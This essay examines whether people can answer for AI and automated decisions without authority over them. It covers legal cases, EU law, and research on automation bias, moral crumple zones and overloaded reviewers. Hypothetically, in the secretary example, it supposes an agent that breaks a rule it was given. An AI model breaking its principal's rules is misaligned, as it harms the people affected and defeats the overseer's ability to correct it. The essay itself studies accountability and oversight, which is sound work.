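An employer's duty to pay for wrongs by its staff depends only partly on control. In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic residential school, the UK Supreme Court listed five reasons for holding employers liable. One was that the employer has some control over the employee, but others were that the employer created the risk and is more likely than the employee to be able to pay. This shows that a party can be liable without much authority, but not that it can be answerable without any, since a company could pay in full without telling the victim anything.

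Strict liability for defective products also doesn't require authority over the decision, though authority still matters to some extent. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, can make manufacturers liable for defects that arise after the sale if software updates they control cause those defects.

*AI Enabled Weapons* (Jenks and Roff, 2022) describes the current theory of command responsibility, which makes military commanders criminally liable for foreseeable violations of the law of war by their subordinates, even without evidence that the commander shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind. Jenks and Roff argue that AI-enabled weapons will force this theory to change. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies it to commanders who had effective control over their forces and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report the crimes.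 One difficulty is that a commander can prevent an autonomous weapon from being used by keeping it in storage, but can't report it for prosecution.

### Taking responsibility at will

Champagne and Tonkens describe a commander who accepts blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, and they compare this to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for other officers' actions as part of the job. The commander seems closer to being answerable without authority.

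But their commander also decides whether to deploy the weapons and, to be prudent, should leave them behind if unsure how they will behave. Nobody should use the weapons unless someone is willing to accept responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens add that a commander who signs under coercion isn't responsible, though whoever applied the pressure arguably is. Their agreement therefore depends on authority, because it gives a person who can refuse to use the weapons a strong reason to be careful. *A Moral Bind?* describes a similar rule from Taddeo and Blanchard, under which armies may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility in advance.

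In 2022 Kiener argued that such an agreement can't make anyone blameworthy, because blame is appropriate only when someone is at fault, and then it is appropriate with or without the agreement. The law can punish people who aren't at fault, but that raises a different problem. Punishing a commander who had to accept the risk of punishment as part of the job is about as unfair as ordinary strict liability, but if commanders are free to decline that risk, there may be nobody to punish.

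Kiener thinks people can take on answerability even after the harm has happened. Kiener's (2025) book on the lorry-driver case treats taking responsibility as a possible normative power, meaning a power to change what people owe one another by an act such as promising or consenting.

Suppose an engineer tested the cameras of an autonomous lorry. The cameras worked perfectly, but the lorry killed a child for reasons nobody could have foreseen. If this is a real responsibility gap, the engineer isn't answerable. But on Kiener's view she can go to the parents and make herself answerable. She then owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology and an effort to prevent further accidents. The parents can insist on these things or release her from them. Kiener thinks this gives them an active part in what follows, instead of leaving them with only an insurance claim.

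People can take answerability only for systems they helped to develop or use. Kiener holds that these people may have a duty to take it if the harm is severe and nobody else could do so in a meaningful way. Organisations could also make taking answerability a condition of certain jobs, since having to explain is a much lighter burden than being punished.

This is the best counterexample to the premise, because the engineer had no authority over what the lorry did. But to explain the accident she needs access to the lorry's records, and to prevent another one she needs her company to act on what she learns. If her employer refuses both, she has taken on obligations she can't meet, and the parents are little better off than April was with Herbert. She can answer for the accident without having had authority over the original decision, but not very well without some influence over what happens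 next.

*Find the Gap* gives a reason to care about that influence. It argues that the humans in a system are the ones who can appreciate moral reasons, and that holding them responsible should aim more at getting them to act better in future than at blaming them. On that view, there isn't much point in questioning someone who can't change anything.

### A secretary that declined the wrong meetings

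Baum and colleagues work out what authority a person needs over an AI agent that makes dozens of small decisions an hour. Their example is a secretary agent for the leader of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges or declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. She would lose most of the benefit of a secretary if she approved every action, but she would miss much of what matters to her if she only reviewed overall patterns now and then.

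Over one week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, even though supervising students is one of the leader's most important duties. She could have approved every refusal herself without noticing the pattern, so authority over each decision isn't always the most useful kind.

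Baum and colleagues want her to exercise authority mainly in advance, in a repeating cycle:

1. She writes an agenda, which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a matter back to her.
2. The agent works within the agenda.
3. She inspects what it did, with comments from the people affected, and revises the agenda.

After seeing the refusals, for example, she might add a rule that students take priority over journalists. She may not have realised she wanted this rule until she saw what the agent did without it.

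She must answer for harms that her role requires her to guard against, even if she was careful. She might justify the refusals by showing that they were right, or concede that they were wrong but excuse herself on the grounds that she couldn't reasonably have known that the agenda had a gap. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request.

Baum and colleagues also sort failures by who must answer for them. Applied to the secretary, their categories are roughly these:

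- *Harm despite a careful agenda*: the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have anticipated. The group leader must answer, but isn't to blame.
- *Specification failure*: she left supervision out of the agenda, although her job obviously required it. She must answer and may deserve blame.
- *Inspection failure*: the records showed the refusals piling up, but she didn't read them. Again she must answer and may deserve blame. If the system kept no usable records, the provider, meaning the company that built it, must answer.
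- *Translation failure*: she gave students priority, but the system couldn't put this into a form the agent could follow. The provider must answer.
- *Compliance failure*: the agent had the rule in a usable form and broke it. The provider must answer.

More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm, as Kiener had argued about autonomous vehicles.

A formal proof would rule out some of these failures. Suppose the provider proves that the agent never sends unpublished work to anyone outside a list that the leader approves. If the proof's assumptions hold, the agent can't break this rule. If a manuscript then reaches a careless colleague on the list, the leader can't blame the provider and has to explain why she approved him.

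According to Baum and colleagues, she need only write and maintain the agenda to guard against harm in this role. That seems too strong, since she could also tell her students that software handles her mail and give them another way to reach her. And if a student has already gone a month without supervision, a better agenda for next month won't make up for it.

So far, the account also covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents. It leaves out institutions and people who share control, as Cabinet and two departments did in Robodebt. Even the research leader may have to include rules from her university or a funder. She could explain that she had to follow them, but only the university or funder could defend them.

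Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet the technical conditions for this kind of oversight. They conclude that if high-risk uses require such oversight, those uses should wait.

Still, the example suggests which powers answerability requires. The leader must be able to set the agent's terms, find out what it did, change it, and stop using it, but she needn't decide each meeting. The student also needs a person who can still give him an appointment. For decisions that nobody can reverse, such as a missile launch, a person who objects can only hope to influence the rules beforehand or the next launch.

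### Where the law looks for the decision

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned wrong information from the airline's chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

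Probably no one at Air Canada had decided what the chatbot would tell Moffatt, but the airline had authority over its website. The tribunal found the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case doesn't establish that companies are liable for every false statement their software makes. Moffatt received compensation but little explanation. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system it was.

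European law sometimes requires a human to be available. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to get a human to intervene, state their case and contest the decision, whether or not it is provably correct.

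In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) considered who makes the decision when one company scores people and another acts on the score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse almost every loan applicant whose score is too low.

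The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If it weren't, SCHUFA would have no duty to give the woman information about the decision, and the lender generally wouldn't have that information to give. The court looked for the step that actually determined the outcome, much as the argument from truth recommends. A company therefore can't safely assume that it avoids Article 22 just because a person formally takes the last step.

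The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later case about what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used. According to Mondaq, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because people can't easily understand them.

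A formal proof alone would presumably fail this test too. But the court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a verifier can sometimes prove such statements. April could then learn what different data would have got her the job, but not why the company cared about that data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the exception easier for companies to use.

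The EU's AI Act deals more directly with authority. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

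Baum and colleagues argue that authority in advance is compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context. It is less clear who would have which duties, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda for an agent could count as such a change.

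Organisations have more time to work this out because an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until the hiring duties apply, job applicants like April must rely mainly on Article 22, which lets them ask for a human only after the software has decided.

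## Whether human overseers can answer for what they approve

If April gets a human to review her rejected application, that person has to do more than repeat the software's decision. Laws that require human oversight assume that people can judge automated decisions well enough to answer for them. Researchers have studied this for more than 40 years, and many of their results are discouraging.

### Watching a machine that does the job better

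*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers of industrial plants who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without practice, so a former expert may be close to a novice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

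Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in companies installing a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asking the operator to check that it is working. If the rules are precise, the computer applies them faster than anyone can follow, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can still judge whether the decisions are acceptable, but Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator should prevail when the two disagree.

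If a formal proof showed that the computer follows its rules, the operator would no longer have to check that it does, but would still have to judge whether the rules are acceptable. The proof would probably also leave the operator with even less to do each day.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) described how a human operator can bear the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

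In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could no longer work, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. He should have pointed it down. But the nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

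American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny them, but points out that the two junior pilots had mostly flown planes that pilots monitor more than they fly. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot worked correctly, so only the pilots could have failed.

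A proof of correctness could have the same effect. If a specification lets software hand control to a person whenever its sensors fail, the software can meet the specification even if the person then crashes.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story came out.

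Experiments on blame also give mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI system rather than another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes two conflicting earlier studies of cars. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

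*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to an AI system and when they can't. The comparison is realistic because software can't pay damages, so any share of fault jurors would have given it has to go to someone else. If that share goes to the victim, they may recover nothing, because many American states deny damages to a victim who is more than half at fault.

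### When approval only reassures people

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring oversight can do harm. Green compared 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave. London police officers who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, they often do so to detain people it would have released. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

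Green argues that if people can't do what a policy asks of them, the policy gives the public a false sense of security and moves responsibility from agency leaders to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

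Human involvement seems to reassure people. In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people rated different ways for the EU to make political decisions. They considered decisions by an algorithm alone less legitimate than decisions by politicians. But when politicians decided with an algorithm's help, people rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided without one. The participants only read descriptions, so they couldn't tell whether the politicians would use their own judgment or approve whatever the algorithm suggested, and Green worries that the public can't tell either.

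Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and to win public approval before using the algorithm. This fits the argument from accountability fairly well, because the people who chose the system have to explain themselves to someone who can stop them. Green criticizes only human judgment at the moment of each decision, so the criticism does not apply to other kinds of human authority.

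### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks effectively:

- *Causal power*: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which action would prevent the harm.
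- *Self-control*: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

In their view, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, whatever their intentions. A racist who overrules a university's admissions software to keep out applicants of colour is responsible for doing so, but that intention means they aren't an effective overseer.

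Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also warn that holding overseers to account can backfire. An overseer who must file a report after overruling the software may let a bad result stand if they doubt they could justify overruling it in writing.

An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a situation close to Herbert's. They had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

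These people could refuse the advice, so causal power wasn't the problem. Some may have shared the system's biases. But even a fair-minded overseer would have a problem with epistemic access, because discrimination is hard to see in a single application. April's rejection might look reasonable on its own, and Herbert would need figures on hundreds of candidates to notice a pattern.

People also let errors through because correcting them is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it.

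Training may help overseers judge automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decisions in war, but they may also differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the training caused the difference.

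### Whether people improve the decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

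The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
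| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse newer experiments on generative AI, and the agents have so far extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

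The experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that few of the studies had told participants whether their decisions turned out well. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI system, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Results were worse when participants got explanations without feedback. This comparison across different studies is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people need to find out when an explanation has misled them.

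Many real overseers never find out whether some of their decisions were wrong. Herbert can see how the people he hires perform, but he will probably never learn that someone he rejected would have been excellent.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, and each time they had seven seconds to pick an action. Some could choose from six actions. For others, an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. In the first nine rounds, the system left the correct action available.

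Participants with only one available action made better decisions than the rest because they had little chance to choose badly. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but they didn't hold the system's developer more responsible. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but their decisions were no better.

The oversight that produced a feeling of responsibility also produced more crashes. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But in the tenth round every action led to a crash, and the questions about responsibility came right after it. The participants with several options felt responsible for an accident they couldn't have prevented. An overseer's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that they had control, and a company could create that feeling by offering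 options that make no difference.

### More output than people can review

Even a capable overseer needs time, and AI systems are producing work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled, and the company later began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

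The code doesn't seem to have suffered much. Developers undid more changes than before, but that number grew more slowly than the total number of changes. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully. Still, reviewers with twice the work probably didn't understand each change as well as they used to.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but less than 30% of changes by people who run fleets of AI agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, the share for this group was already only about 50%, so the agents probably explain only part of the gap.

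Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. That is sensible when there is too much to read, but a reviewer who knows a change only from an AI summary can't answer for much that the summary leaves out.

Li and colleagues offer a way to ration review. Suppose each step of a long task goes right with a probability of at least *p*, provided the earlier steps did. Then *L* steps in a row all go right with a probability of at least *p*ᴸ. To keep this at or above some target τ, checks can be at most

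L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. If *p* is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, *L** is 13, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. Li and colleagues would also put a check before anything irreversible. A reviewer could give eight checks proper attention, which they couldn't do for a hundred. The difficulty is knowing *p*, especially for a new system.

### Scapegoats or badly equipped overseers

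The argument from accountability might seem to defeat itself. Institutions meet the requirement that someone answer for automated decisions by putting a person's name on them. That person takes the blame for things they couldn't control, and the people who could control those things are less likely to be blamed than before.

This is a strong objection to laws and company policies that require only a signature. It is weaker against the argument itself, which holds that answering for a decision requires authority over it. The person in a moral crumple zone lacks that authority, or has it only on paper. Anyone who finds that person's treatment unfair presumably thinks whoever had control should answer instead, and a defender of the argument would agree. But if institutions usually respond to demands for accountability by finding scapegoats, the defender needs to specify what an overseer must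 have before anyone may hold them to account.

An optimist could say that the evidence only shows what overseers need in order to answer for what they approve: time, information, competence and the power to refuse. The experiments partly support this. The cadets did better than the public, feedback seems to help people use explanations, and people who know a task well improve on the machine.

But some of these things take up the time that automation was supposed to save. Australian compliance officers, working at their pre-Robodebt rate, would have needed 43 years to get through the scheme's planned cases. In other settings, such as missile defence, there is no extra time to give overseers. Where the machine decides better than the person, giving the person more power to refuse may lead to more mistakes.

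Human overseers can answer for what they approve in some jobs but not all. A hospital can give a radiologist enough time and training to judge an AI system's findings. If an institution can't give its overseers the time and training they need, or won't pay for it, it shouldn't ask them to answer for individual decisions. Baum and colleagues call perfunctory oversight "oversight theatre", and hold that it doesn't fulfil anyone's duty to guard against harm. The managers who set up this kind of oversight should have to explain it.

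### Answering without improving accuracy

Most of the experiments measure whether people make decisions more accurate, not whether they can answer for those decisions. Suppose a doctor approves 1,000 diagnoses by an AI system, all of them correct. She has not made the diagnoses more accurate. But if she examined each scan and would have objected to a wrong diagnosis, she can tell a patient why she accepted the diagnosis. A colleague who approved the same 1,000 without looking at the scans can answer only for his decision to trust the system.

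A person can therefore answer for a decision they didn't improve, but only if they would have responded had something been wrong. To find out whether an overseer would respond, somebody has to observe them when something is wrong. Airports do this by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of bags and recording whether the screener notices. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Planted cases avoid this problem if the overseer learns right after each one that it was a test.

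Accuracy still matters, because an overseer's mistakes harm other people. Leaving ethical and legal considerations aside, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should be involved at all if people could do best by always following the AI system's advice. Accountability is one of those considerations, but a patient might reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis that nobody can personally defend to a wrong one with a sincere explanation.

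### When a proof is more reliable than any reviewer

Overruling a reliable system can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The same problem can arise in an office. Suppose a benefits agency's software provably applies the law, but 10 of its 100,000 decisions are wrong because of bad data. A careful reviewer catches half of these errors but also wrongly reverses one in every thousand correct decisions. Reviewing every decision would correct 5 errors and introduce about 100.

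Now suppose the reviewer looks only at complaints, and 8 of the 10 people with wrong decisions complain, along with 92 others. With the same error rates, the reviewer would fix about 4 wrong decisions and probably overturn no correct ones. Reviewers do much more good where something suggests the proof's assumptions have failed, such as a complaint or a conflict between two records. Reviewing complaints works only if the people affected know they can complain and are able to, but many people who received Robodebt letters weren't able to.

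Nobody should have to sign the other 99,900 decisions. If someone did, applicants would believe that a person had considered their case, and the signer could be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. The officials who decided to rely on the proof can answer for that decision by explaining what the proof covers and assumes, and why they expected human review of every case to do more harm than good. They would also need to have some staff regularly decide cases by hand, or nobody would be competent to judge the complaints.

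Mathematicians already divide the work in a similar way. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it would make little sense for anyone to read the whole thing looking for a mistake. The people who certified the formal statement of the theorem could read and understand it because it was short, and they can defend their judgment that it matches what Riemann meant.
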